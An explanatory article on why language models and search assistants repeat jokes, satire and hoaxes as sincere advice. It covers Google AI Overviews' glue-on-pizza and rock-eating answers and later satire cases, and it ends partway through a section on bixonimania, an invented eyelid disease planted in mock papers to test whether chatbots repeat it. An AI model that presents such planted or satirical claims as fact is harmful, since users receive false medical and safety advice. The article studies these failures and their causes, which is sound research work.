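# Context-mixing failures in language models: why jokes come back as advice

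## How text from different sources is combined in a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Google's search summaries, learns to write by processing a very large collection of web pages, forum threads, novels, news reports, scientific papers and computer code. A context-mixing failure is an answer that uses content from one kind of source as if it came from another. For example, Google's summaries presented a forum joke about putting glue on pizza as cooking advice. A joke-as-fact error is a context-mixing failure that presents satire, sarcasm or a hoax as sincere information. "Source" covers both where a text comes from and its writer's purpose, so a satire site and a recipe blog are different sources even when both discuss pizza.

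Two other kinds of false answer are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, the model invents the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It returned three different dates, all wrong, and presumably no document gives any of them as his birthday. In the second, the model repeats a false claim that people sincerely made. Most people who write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis believe it, so a model that repeats the claim as health advice gives bad advice but keeps the claim in its original context.

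The term "hallucination" is not much help in describing this problem. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, reserves the word for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the model's input. It classes a false statement that the training data supports as a failure of factuality. Under this definition, a joke repeated from the training data is not a hallucination.

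### Pretraining and the missing label

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so that the token that came next in the document gets a higher probability. The penalty at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%.

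This penalty is calculated the same way for a joke as for a recipe. A model lowers it by matching how often each continuation follows each stretch of text, so truth matters only to the extent that people write true things. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues concluded that such statistical methods are poorly suited to distinguishing correct from incorrect information.

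Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 35% came from English web pages, 35% from code, 24% from scientific and technical material, and 5% from web pages in other languages. The smaller research mixture in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) is divided into finer categories, including the forum site Reddit (11.9%), news (8.8%), books (8.1%) and Wikipedia (6.0%). Developers filter such material; Reflection AI, for example, sorted its English web text into twenty tiers by quality and kept the top nine. A well-written parody may well score highly, because the tiers are based on quality rather than sincerity.

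Documents vary in length, but models train on sequences of a fixed length, so developers pack documents end to end and cut the result into equal pieces. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard practice of the time. Software drew documents at random and put an end marker between them. The model then predicted each token from everything earlier in the sequence, which could include the end of an unrelated document. For example, a news story might follow a block of code.

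To measure the damage, they trained models with 1.3 billion weights on the same 150 billion tokens under different arrangements. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, letting the model use only text from the current document lowered its average perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, from 9.07 to 8.08. Its score on two sets of factual questions rose from 8.0% to 11.0%. The restriction increased running time by about 4%. Reflection AI now applies it routinely. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reproduces the benefit where training text is scarce, but notes that using text from neighbouring documents can help when the documents are related.

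This packing is probably only a small cause of context mixing. If a joke is packed next to a recipe, hiding the joke stops it from affecting the model's predictions of the recipe text, but training on both documents still adjusts the same weights.

An experiment on novels gives some idea of how sharing weights between sources affects a model. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two copies of BERT, an older Google model that guesses hidden words from the words on either side. One trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and half a billion words of novels. On unseen novels, the mixed model guessed 66% of hidden words correctly, against 54% for the Wikipedia model. On unseen Wikipedia articles it scored slightly lower, 63% against 65%, although it did better there on words such as "you" and "could". Some of that two-point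 loss may be because the mixed model trained on less Wikipedia text.

Roland and So had the mixed model generate fifty sentences with no prompt. About half contained dialogue and another quarter narrated characters' thoughts or actions, although novels had supplied only a quarter of the model's training words. These proportions are weak evidence, because the sample is small and the method of generating the sentences favours common words. Still, the same weights plainly encoded both encyclopedia and romance-novel text, and without a prompt to select between them, the model tended to produce fiction.

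Packed text generally doesn't label the source of each document. Reflection AI keeps a record that links every stretch of tokens to its source document, but uses it to check the mixture before training starts. Its packing step marks document boundaries with an end marker, a segment number and a position count that restarts with each new document, but these marks don't show the model what kind of document each one is. Some researchers attach a document's web domain to the text during training, which is called source labelling. Otherwise the model must infer the source from the wording. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy of things to infer from the text so far, starting with its language and narrowing to its genre, its author and finally its attitude, which includes sarcasm.

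### The mixture formula

Riechers and colleagues write the probability of a whole text as a weighted sum over the sources that could have produced it. Dividing the probability of the text with one more word by the probability of the text without it gives the prediction for that word:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ over sources [ P(source | text so far) × P(next word | source, text so far) ]

The first factor is how likely each source is, given the text so far. The second is how likely that source is to continue with a given word. The model never has to compute either factor separately, but a model that predicts mixed text as well as possible will behave as if it had computed both.

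In an example with invented figures, the only two sources are a joke forum and a set of recipe sites, and "add glue" counts as a single word. After a question about runny pizza sauce, "add glue" has a probability of 0.3 on the joke forum and 0.0001 on the recipe sites.

| What the text so far suggests | Chance of joke forum | Calculation | Probability of "add glue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cooking question | 2% | 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.0001 | about 0.6% |
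| Something that reads like a forum post | 40% | 0.40 × 0.3 + 0.60 × 0.0001 | about 12% |
| A source known to be a recipe site | 0% | 1 × 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The recipe sites contribute almost nothing to the first two results. Even a 2% chance that the text comes from the forum makes the glue about sixty times as likely as it would be on a recipe site. To get from the first row to the second, the wording need only be about 33 times as likely on the forum as on the recipe sites. A little slang or a missing capital letter, repeated over a sentence or two, could plausibly be enough.

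Once the model has written "add glue", those words become part of the text so far, and the same arithmetic raises the probability that the source is the joke forum from 2% to about 98%. The next sentence will then tend to elaborate on the joke. Whether the model writes "add glue" at all also depends on how the system is set to choose words. A system that always takes the most probable word would never pick a 0.6% option, while one that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities would pick it about once in 160 attempts.

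Riechers and colleagues tested the underlying theory on artificial data. In one experiment, half the training sequences mentioned a Mr. Wonka and half a Mr. Dursley, among filler words. The trained model predicted the first name in a sequence with low confidence and every later one with high confidence, because the first name showed which kind of text it was. In another experiment, a model trained on flips from many differently biased coins was tested on a fair coin. Its predictions got worse at first, because a few heads or tails in a row suggested a biased coin, and recovered only after more flips. A short prompt can similarly mislead a language model about what kind of text it has been given.

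These are toy cases, and the theory covers only text of the kind the model trained on. Commercial assistants also go through fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and often through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that graders prefer. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it less closely afterwards. The formula therefore explains why a joke can surface and what makes this more likely, but it can't be used to calculate a finished product's error rate.

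### Retrieval

Many assistants use retrieval to supplement what their weights store. The system turns the user's question into a search, fetches web pages or other documents, and adds their text to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes an answer from the documents, without any change to its weights.

A single retrieved page can therefore largely determine the answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the search returns one page, a joke recommending glue. The model follows the page 80% of the time, and in those cases it repeats the suggestion 90% of the time, so the page alone gives glue a probability of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. In the other 20% of cases, the model answers from its weights. If these give glue a probability of 0.0001, they add 0.002 percentage points to the total. A model that learned cooking only from the best cookbooks, and whose weights gave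 glue a probability of zero, would still suggest it 72% of the time.

The result in that example depends heavily on the 80% figure, and real models vary. Bang and colleagues discuss FaithEval, a test of about 4,900 problems, some of which include a passage that contradicts common knowledge. Models often ignored such a passage and answered from what they had learned in training. FaithEval counts this as a failure because it tests whether answers follow the passage, but ignoring the passage would be desirable if it were a joke about glue.

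Models stay close to the source text when they write ordinary summaries. Bang and colleagues report that in December 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o strayed from the source in only 1.5% of cases on one leaderboard. A faithful summary of a joke page would also score well on such a test.

### Telling the two routes apart

Misplaced content can reach an answer through the model's weights, which are set in training, or through a page retrieved for that question. A developer can remove a bad page from search results in an afternoon, but correcting a bad association in the weights requires further training. The answer may look the same in either case, so the developer needs other evidence to identify the source.

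| Evidence | Points to the training route | Points to the retrieval route |
|---|---|---|
| Links shown | No link, or linked pages that lack the claim | A linked page with the claim, ideally in the same words |
| Timing | The claim was in circulation before the model's training data ends, and the error outlasts the page | The error appears soon after the page does, or stops when the page disappears, with the model unchanged |
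| Search switched off | The same model still makes the error | The error goes away |

If a hoax first appeared after a model's training data ends, the weights cannot hold it, so timing can be nearly conclusive evidence that the hoax came from outside the weights. Weights stay fixed between training runs, which is why, in an example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose knowledge stops in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. The date of an old joke is much weaker evidence, because the joke may be both in the weights and on a page that the search returns.

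A link in an answer shows that the system found a page, but the claim it accompanies may have come from the model's weights. If the answer's wording matches the page's, the claim is more likely to have come from the page, especially if the wording is odd.

The most direct way to test whether an error comes from a model's weights or from a web page it retrieved is to switch search off and keep the model the same. Kalai and colleagues did this when they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave wrong titles without searching the web, so the errors came from the models themselves. But an error that persists without search shows only that the weights can produce it, and they may not have produced the original answer. A better test would leave search on, replace the joke page with a sincere one and see whether the answer changes, though outsiders can rarely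 do this with a commercial product.

Reports of AI errors often omit the details needed for any of these tests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends that descriptions of what a model can do specify the surrounding system, its tools and its method of choosing words. This advice also applies to reports of errors.

### Imitative falsehoods, an earlier account

Before search-connected chatbots became common, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) named part of this problem. It calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the answer has high likelihood on the model's training text. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 said that coughing can help stop a heart attack, a false claim it had learned from what people write. The paper contrasts such answers with errors a model makes because it has failed to learn something, as when GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1,241 and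 123 (it is 152,643).

TruthfulQA tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of false beliefs. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model made a harmless remark about glass, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

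The evidence favours imitation over confusing phrasing as the explanation. Lin and colleagues had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the remaining ones could have been unfair to large models, perhaps because of their phrasing. To check, they wrote questions with the same syntax that didn't probe a misconception, and larger models did better on these than smaller ones.

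Most of the examples are sincere mistakes, but a few are context-mixing failures. GPT-3 generated the claim that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. It also generated advice that anyone who suspects a real person of being a vampire should invite that person in and stake them.

Later evidence has weakened the worry that bigger models would be less truthful. Lin and colleagues themselves proposed fine-tuning as a remedy, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which later training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The test is also no longer a good measure. Bang and colleagues found that its questions had leaked into training data and that some of its official answers were wrong. More than 200 answers from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, about a quarter of the whole test, could have been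 correct even though a common scoring method marked them as false.

Likelihood given the source that the prompt suggests explains a model's falsehoods more precisely than likelihood across the training text as a whole. An early hint of this was that changing the prompt in the original test considerably changed how truthful GPT-3 was. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that a model implicitly infers a hidden concept behind the text as it predicts, and Riechers and colleagues later derived such behaviour from the training objective itself. Kalai and colleagues added that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none, so imitation cannot account for all falsehoods.

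The 2021 definition of an imitative falsehood does not cover retrieval. It requires the falsehood to be likely under the training text, but a joke on a fetched page need not appear in that text, and the model may have given it almost no probability before the search ran.

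## Glue on pizza and a rock a day: Google's AI Overviews in May 2024

In mid-May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to all its users in the United States. These are short answers with links, written by a customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, and shown above the usual search results. Google had tested the feature for about a year on people who opted in, but within days of the launch users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. In the two best known, Google recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. The first began as a joke on a forum and the second as a joke in a satirical newspaper.

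### The glue answer

When someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza", the overview first suggested mixing cheese into the sauce, with the muddled explanation that this "helps add moisture to the cheese and dry out the sauce" (Gruber, 2024). It then said to add about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce to make it tackier.

Landymore's *The Reason That Google's AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza* says the advice probably came from a comment that a Reddit user called Fucksmith had posted 11 years earlier, in a thread headed "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". The comment recommended mixing an eighth of a cup of Elmer's glue into the sauce, according to Foodie's *PSA — Please Don't Use Glue To Make Cheese Stick To Pizza*. Google's answer gave the same quantity, which is strong evidence even without a link to the thread, because two people would be unlikely to choose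 that amount independently. Google later confirmed that the advice came from a discussion forum but didn't say which one.

The top comment in the same thread gave a sensible answer, "Too much sauce, bro", while the glue comment had only eight upvotes. Nobody outside Google knows why the system used the glue comment instead. One possible reason is that it reads like a step in a recipe, with an ingredient and a quantity, and the overview was a list of things to try.

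### The rocks answer

The second query was "how many rocks should i eat". The answer was based on text from The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, but Google's overview linked to a copy of the article on the website of ResFrac, a company that makes geological software. ResFrac posted the copy, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), because the geologist in The Onion's photograph was one of its advisers. In May 2024 the company added a note welcoming "our AI visitors" and confirming that Google's overview listed the page as a source.

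The wording of the answer, as Gruber recorded it, follows the copy closely.

| ResFrac's copy of the Onion article | Google's answer |
|---|---|
| "Geologists at UC Berkeley recommended" | "According to UC Berkeley geologists" |
| "eating at least one small rock per day" | "eating at least one small rock per day" |
| "vitamins and minerals critical to digestive health" | "minerals and vitamins that are important for digestive health" |

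Google's answer then added that "some say" eating pebbles regularly is a bad idea because they can get stuck in the large intestine. ResFrac's copy contains no such warning. Its closest line is about overzealous Americans who went to hospital after trying to eat boulders. The warning must have come from another page or from the model's weights. The answer therefore presented a joke as the experts' view and sincere medical advice as a dissenting opinion.

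The answer also varied between searches. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* reports that Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter, got a recommendation to eat one to three rocks a day. Another reporter got an answer that "the right rocks" can be good for you. The system was evidently writing a new answer each time, so a screenshot records only one of many possible versions.

Later press accounts have sometimes merged the two incidents. In an article about food bloggers, iAfrica blamed the glue advice on a failure to recognise satire from The Onion, and attributed it to AI Mode, a separate Google search feature that came later. The Onion's article was about rocks, and the glue advice came from Reddit. *Google tweaking AI Overview after search result gaffes* attributed the glue advice to "a child's Reddit post", a detail that no other account supports. The BBC had been more careful in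 *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, from May 2024, which described both answers and said that some of Google's bad answers seemed to come from Reddit comments or Onion articles. A later writer could easily have shortened that to a single source.

### How republication removed the satirical setting

On The Onion's website, the rocks article appears under the newspaper's name and among other joke headlines. ResFrac's website carried the same text among material on geology and engineering. The copied text didn't mention The Onion, and the only trace of the original was a link labeled "Read the full article". To a system that judges a page partly by the site it is on, the copy would have looked like a geology company's report on geologists.

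Google's summary then removed more of the context by crediting the claim to UC Berkeley geologists, who are characters in the joke. The actual publisher was a software company quoting a satirical newspaper. One Foot Tsunami's blog post *Warning* (2024) points out that Google's ordinary results also returned the rocks text but listed the source more clearly, which made Google itself look less confidently wrong.

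Platformer suggested that Google could make a lot of progress toward preventing such errors just by removing The Onion from its news sources, but blocking The Onion's web address would have missed ResFrac's republished copy.

The loss of setting can explain only part of the rock error, because the rock article itself is plainly a joke. Its geologist describes a 5-pound cobblestone as medium-sized and recommends hiding loose rocks in peanut butter or ice cream. If Google's system read the glue comment on Reddit, that comment still had its setting, because the replies around it would have been visible.

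### Google's explanation

Google explained the errors on 30 May 2024 in a blog post by Liz Reid, its head of search. Reid wrote that the model behind AI Overviews works with Google's ranking systems rather than "simply generating an output based on training data", and is designed to show only information that top web results back up. She argued that overviews therefore generally don't make things up. When they go wrong, she wrote, the usual causes are a misread query, a misread nuance of language on a web page, or a shortage of good information.

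Reid blamed the rocks answer on a data void, a question with so little serious coverage on the web that a joke or hoax may be the best match. Before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat or written seriously about it. The Onion had published a satirical article on the subject, which ResFrac had republished. The overview, in Reid's words, "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites that dealt with the question.

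Reid attributed the glue advice instead to forum posts. Forums are often a good source of first-hand experience, Reid said, but some overviews had featured "sarcastic or troll-y content" from them. Reid also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including ones showing dangerous advice about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

The glue and rocks answers were real. Reid's post discusses both as genuine errors, and Newton reproduced the rocks answer. A Verge article, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, reported that Google was still giving the glue advice at the time of writing.

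### Testing the explanation

The evidence supports Google's main claim that these answers came from pages the system fetched. For the rocks answer, it includes a link to the page and a near-copy of its wording. Both jokes were old enough to have been in Gemini's training data too, so their age doesn't show which source the answers came from. The rocks answer had gone by the time Newton published, a few days after it went viral, but that doesn't identify the source either, because Google could have stopped showing overviews for that query. Doing so would hide the error whether it came from a fetched page or from training data.

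Nobody outside Google could test the same model with search switched off. The closest substitute is a trial in Proof News' *Don’t Ask AI Which Rocks You Can Lick*, where a geologist asked five leading models questions about rocks and judged Gemini's answers the most accurate. This is weak evidence that Gemini's weights were not the problem, because the sample was small and the Gemini model in the trial may have differed from the customised one in search.

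A Google spokesperson would not confirm to MIT Technology Review that the feature uses retrieval-augmented generation, the standard technical name for this kind of retrieval. In the magazine's article *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*, Chirag Shah, a University of Washington professor who studies search, thought it highly likely. Reid's blog post, though, describes much the same method.

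The data void explains the rocks answer well but the glue answer poorly. Google's spokespeople repeatedly said that the viral errors came from uncommon queries. Platformer objected that how to get cheese to stick to pizza is an ordinary question, and that Google had given good answers to it before AI Overviews. The thread's top comment also counts against a data void, since it gave a usable answer on the page that the system apparently read.

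Google also put most of the blame on the pages and too little on the model that summarised them, though Reid admitted to trouble interpreting satirical content. Search engines have always returned some joke pages, but users could usually recognise them. With AI Overviews, a language model read the page first and rewrote the joke as advice. "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right," said Shah, who faulted the system both for selecting the Reddit post and for writing the answer without checking it.

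An error from the same month shows that the writing step could fail even when the search found a respectable source. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked how many Muslim presidents the United States had had. The overview answered that there had been one, Barack Obama. According to MIT Technology Review, it had drawn on an academic book chapter titled *Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?* The model had turned the question in the title into a statement of fact.

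Google's safeguard against invented claims may have made jokes harder to stop. A rule that every statement must have support in a top web result blocks claims the model made up, but it allows claims from a joke page because the page does contain them. The rocks answer passed this test better than many true answers would, because its wording was so close to the source.

It is harder to say how far all language models share the fault. Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, called gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs" (large language models). That was a reasonable generalisation in 2024, but two other chatbots did better on the glue question. Lopatto's June 2024 article for The Verge, *Google still recommends glue for your pizza*, describes asking Perplexity, a search-connected chatbot, how much glue to put on pizza. Perplexity strongly advised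 against using any and explained that the idea came from a decade-old Reddit joke. ChatGPT also advised against it. But by then the web was full of articles explaining the joke, so Perplexity had an easier task than Google's system had faced in May.

### The fixes

Google said that it had made more than a dozen technical changes. It named these:

- better detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't get an overview;
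- limits on the use of satire and humour;
- limits on user-written content, such as forum posts, where it could give misleading advice;
- fewer overviews for kinds of query where they had not proved helpful, with extra refinements for health.

Reid also reported in the post that content-policy violations occurred on fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries. This figure counts harmful or obscene answers, not errors in general.

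Most of these changes affect which queries get an overview or which pages the model can use. Google didn't describe any of them as a change in how the model reads a page, although limiting satire requires some way to detect it. Suzan Verberne, a professor at Leiden University, told MIT Technology Review that Google could also train the model to identify questions it can't answer and instruct it to assess the quality of each document before using it.

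The most visible change was that overviews appeared less often. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) cites research by BrightEdge, a marketing company, which found that the share of searches with an overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed this, saying BrightEdge's set of queries was unrepresentative. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) reports a much smaller fall, from 27% to 11%. The figures differ too much to show reliably how large the cut was, but both indicate that it was substantial.

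### June 2024: coverage of the error becomes its source

About two weeks after the blog post, Colin McMillen, a developer and former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". The overview again suggested an eighth of a cup. This time it cited a Business Insider article by Katie Notopoulos, who had made and eaten a glue pizza in response to the original error.

Other reporters tried the query. Lopatto's colleagues at The Verge got the same quantity, in an extract from one of The Verge's own articles. Android Authority got a featured snippet instead of an overview. Featured snippets are highlighted passages that Google copies from web pages without using generative AI. This one came from a recent news article and read "an eighth of a cup". 9to5Google found no overview for the query or for similar ones, and concluded that Google had since disabled overviews for them. Roytburg's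 colleagues at Fortune couldn't reproduce the result either.

These results are better evidence for the retrieval route than anything from May. Notopoulos's article was weeks old, so the model is very unlikely to have learned its contents in training. The featured snippet also shows that Google's search system could produce the error without a model writing the answer. Reid had defended AI Overviews by saying that they were about as accurate as featured snippets, and on this query both made the same error.

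News reports about the glue error more likely affected later answers through search than through training, despite Lopatto's joke that every journalist who reports on an error is "training the AI to be wronger". Before May 2024, there was probably no serious page about how much glue belongs on a pizza. By June, established news outlets had published many pages with the words "glue", "pizza" and "1/8 cup" close together. These pages filled the data void and would closely match a search for the quantity. The query's wording also implies that some amount of glue is right, so a system looking for a number would easily find one.

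The error had also changed. Treating the Reddit joke as advice was a joke-as-fact error. A news report that Google recommended an eighth of a cup of glue is sincere and true, but the AI Overview repeated the quantity and left out that the advice was ridiculous. A filter for satire and humour might well let such an article through, and a limit on forum posts would not apply to it.

Roytburg compares the episode to Google bombing, a prank of the 2000s in which people linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography from so many web pages that it became Google's top result for the phrase. Google changed its system in 2007 to prevent this. The pranksters manipulated the results on purpose, whereas the journalists of 2024 were trying to warn people. The journalists' coverage could also help a system that processed it correctly, as Perplexity's answer showed. ResFrac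 similarly improved its page in May 2024 by adding a note in which it thanks The Onion by name and explains that satire can confuse language models.

### Later cases

Google kept the feature and had extended it to many more countries by October 2024. At least two well-reported cases since then show that satire was still getting into its answers.

In 2020, Ben Black, who runs the local news site Cwmbran Life, published an April Fools' story claiming that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran, a town in Wales, for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. Black had made up the number and a quotation from a resident. That afternoon Black marked the story as a prank, but the next day a larger news site copied it without permission. On 1 April 2025, according to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, Black searched for the old stories and found an AI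 Overview that presented the roundabout record as fact. Beneath it was an article from a learning-to-drive website with the same claim.

As with the rocks, sites where readers would expect facts had copied the joke. Black's correction was on Black's own page, and the overview may have come from one of the copies. If it did, labelling the original story more clearly wouldn't have helped. Google told the BBC it was looking into the matter.

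The second case began in 2024, when the comedian Janel Comeau wrote *Cape Breton to create new, more annoying time zone* for The Beaverton, a Canadian satirical site. In the article, the mayor of Cape Breton, an island in Nova Scotia, announces the plan from a pizza restaurant. In June 2025 Comeau found that Google and Meta AI, the assistant from Facebook's parent company, both repeated the story when asked whether the island had its own time zone. Daily Hive's *Google and Meta AI cite satirical article about Canadian time zones* (2025) reproduces the answers. Google's answer put the new zone "12 minutes ahead of mainland Nova Scotia, and 18 minutes behind Newfoundland", copying the words of a quotation Comeau had invented for the mayor. Meta AI's answer included the claim that residents felt ignored. CBC News' *A satirical article said Cape Breton has its own time zone* (2025) also covers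 the incident.

Google's overview cited The Beaverton itself, a year after Google had announced limits on satire. This kind of error is easier when a joke has lost its satirical setting, but it can also happen when the setting is intact. When Daily Hive repeated the search on 11 June, two days after Comeau had posted about it, the AI answer was gone. The top result was timeanddate.com, a reference site for time zones, and Comeau's article was second. A serious source was available, at least by then, so the data void is a weaker excuse here than it was for the rocks.

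The joke also reached a mailing list about time zone data, whose members might have had to deal with its consequences. Olson (2025), in *Cape Breton Island "time zone"*, passed on Comeau's account there and advised members to be alert on 1 April 2026.

### The incident and training data

Many early reports attributed the glue answer to training a language model on Reddit. Google had agreed in February 2024 to pay Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts, and 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* presented the glue answer as a result of that deal. Landymore blamed feeding models as much of the internet as possible. Even ResFrac called the rocks answer an interesting case study in the training of language models, though the same note reported that Google had linked to ResFrac's page.

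The incident is weak evidence for that view. Google's search engine could have found an 11-year-old public comment whether or not Gemini had trained on it, and in June the system repeated the same quantity of glue from articles too new for Gemini to have trained on. Removing every joke from Gemini's training data would probably not have prevented either answer.

Gemini may well have also learned the glue joke in training, which could have made it slightly more likely to repeat the joke from a retrieved page. No published test of AI Overviews separates the effect of training from the effect of the retrieved page.

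Training still matters, because it is how a model learns to tell jokes from advice. Gemini had not learned to do this reliably with the pages it received in May 2024. A model that had never seen satire or sarcasm would probably be worse at it, so removing jokes from the training data could make these errors more common.

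## Bixonimania: an invented disease in joke papers, repeated as medical advice

Google's glue and rocks answers were accidents, and outsiders had to work out the causes from screenshots. In the spring of 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, set up a similar error on purpose. Her team invented an eyelid disease called bixonimania, described it online in two blog posts and two mock research papers full of jokes, and asked chatbots about it. Several described it as real. Because the team knew what it had published and when, the experiment gives unusually good evidence about where the answers came from. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion of most news coverage, that chatbots had read obvious jokes and treated them as fact.

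### What the team published

In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that few of her students, or even of people working in AI, understood how language models are built. She wanted to trace a claim from a loose mention on the web to a chatbot's answer, so she needed a disease nobody had written about.

Bixonimania supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. The name is a hint that the disease is invented, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions. The blog posts went up on Medium in mid-March 2024. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) followed on 26 April and *Bixonimania* (2024) on 6 May, both on Preprints.org, a server where researchers post work before peer review. The name of the papers' lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying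 loser", and the university listed for him doesn't exist. Osmanovic Thunström chose an academic author because she expected AI systems to give more weight to a university researcher than to a company.

The first paper describes a program that detects the disease from photographs with 92% accuracy, which it calls impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and the paper lists funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The second paper reports a randomised trial with "an r-BS design" on "fifty made-up individuals". It reports the strongest effect in people with skin types Q and Z, although the scale dermatologists use runs from I to VI. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which spans green to red.

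Almost everything else in the papers looks like ordinary medical research. The second paper has significance tests, a table of participants' ages and a statement of ethical approval. Three of its nine references, dated 2023 or 2024, have bixonimania in their titles, so the disease appears to have been studied before.

### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes the answers of Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates Copilot's answer to 13 April. Heilig's *BIXONIMANIA & CO* gives the date for Perplexity, and La Nación's *Inventaron una enfermedad y lograron engañar a la IA* (2026) gives the figure. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* describes ChatGPT's later answers.

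| Date | Chatbot | Answer | Papers online by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot | "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition" | Neither |
| April 2024 | Gemini | "a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light" | Neither, or the first |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity | Affects one person in 90,000 | The first, for one day |
| April 2024 | ChatGPT | Helped users judge whether their symptoms matched | Neither, or the first |
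| March 2026 | ChatGPT | "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label" | Both |
| A few days later | ChatGPT | The disease is real | Both |

According to Smithsonian magazine, some of the 2024 answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about eyelid discolouration caused by blue light. Copilot's "indeed" suggests that its user had named the disease. Even without the name, the questions about blue light contained the hoax's central claim, that this light discolours eyelids.

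The chatbots did better when the user described only symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that when she asked about pink eyelids, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and said she spent long hours at a screen and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses, and even then they suggested other conditions first.

OpenAI responded to the 2026 answers by saying that its technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information". ChatGPT's first answer that March fits this claim, but its second doesn't. Two answers are too few to show how often ChatGPT would give either kind.

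### Would the chatbots have invented it anyway?

The experiment had no control condition in which the models were asked the same questions about equally odd disease names that nobody had written about. Language models often elaborate on made-up medical details, so without this comparison it is hard to tell how many of the answers the hoax texts caused.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated detail, such as a laboratory test, a physical sign or a disease, and gave them to six models. They counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the fabricated detail. Error rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. A cautionary instruction in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and lowered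 the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Making the models' choice of words less random didn't significantly reduce errors.

These rates can't serve directly as the missing baseline for bixonimania, because Omar and colleagues put the false detail into a patient's case as an established fact, which invites the error more strongly than asking whether a disease exists. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) is a closer match. It asked five models about orthodontics and included 45 questions naming things that don't exist, so any substantive description of those things had to be invented. A few dozen such questions about eyelid diseases would have given Osmanovic Thunström the baseline.

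The 2025 study is also relevant to OpenAI's reply. Respan, a software vendor, describes a follow-up in which GPT-5 made the error in 65% of cases under the same procedure, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Neither model is current, but the result shows that a newer model isn't necessarily better at this task.

The content of the answers partly makes up for the missing control. Copilot's phrase "relatively rare" is weak evidence, because a model could say that about any unfamiliar disease. But Perplexity's prevalence of one person in 90,000 can't be guessed from the name and exactly matches the first paper, so its answer almost certainly drew on the hoax. Gemini's answer almost certainly did too, since the name doesn't suggest blue light as a cause, unless the user had already mentioned blue light.

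### Search or training

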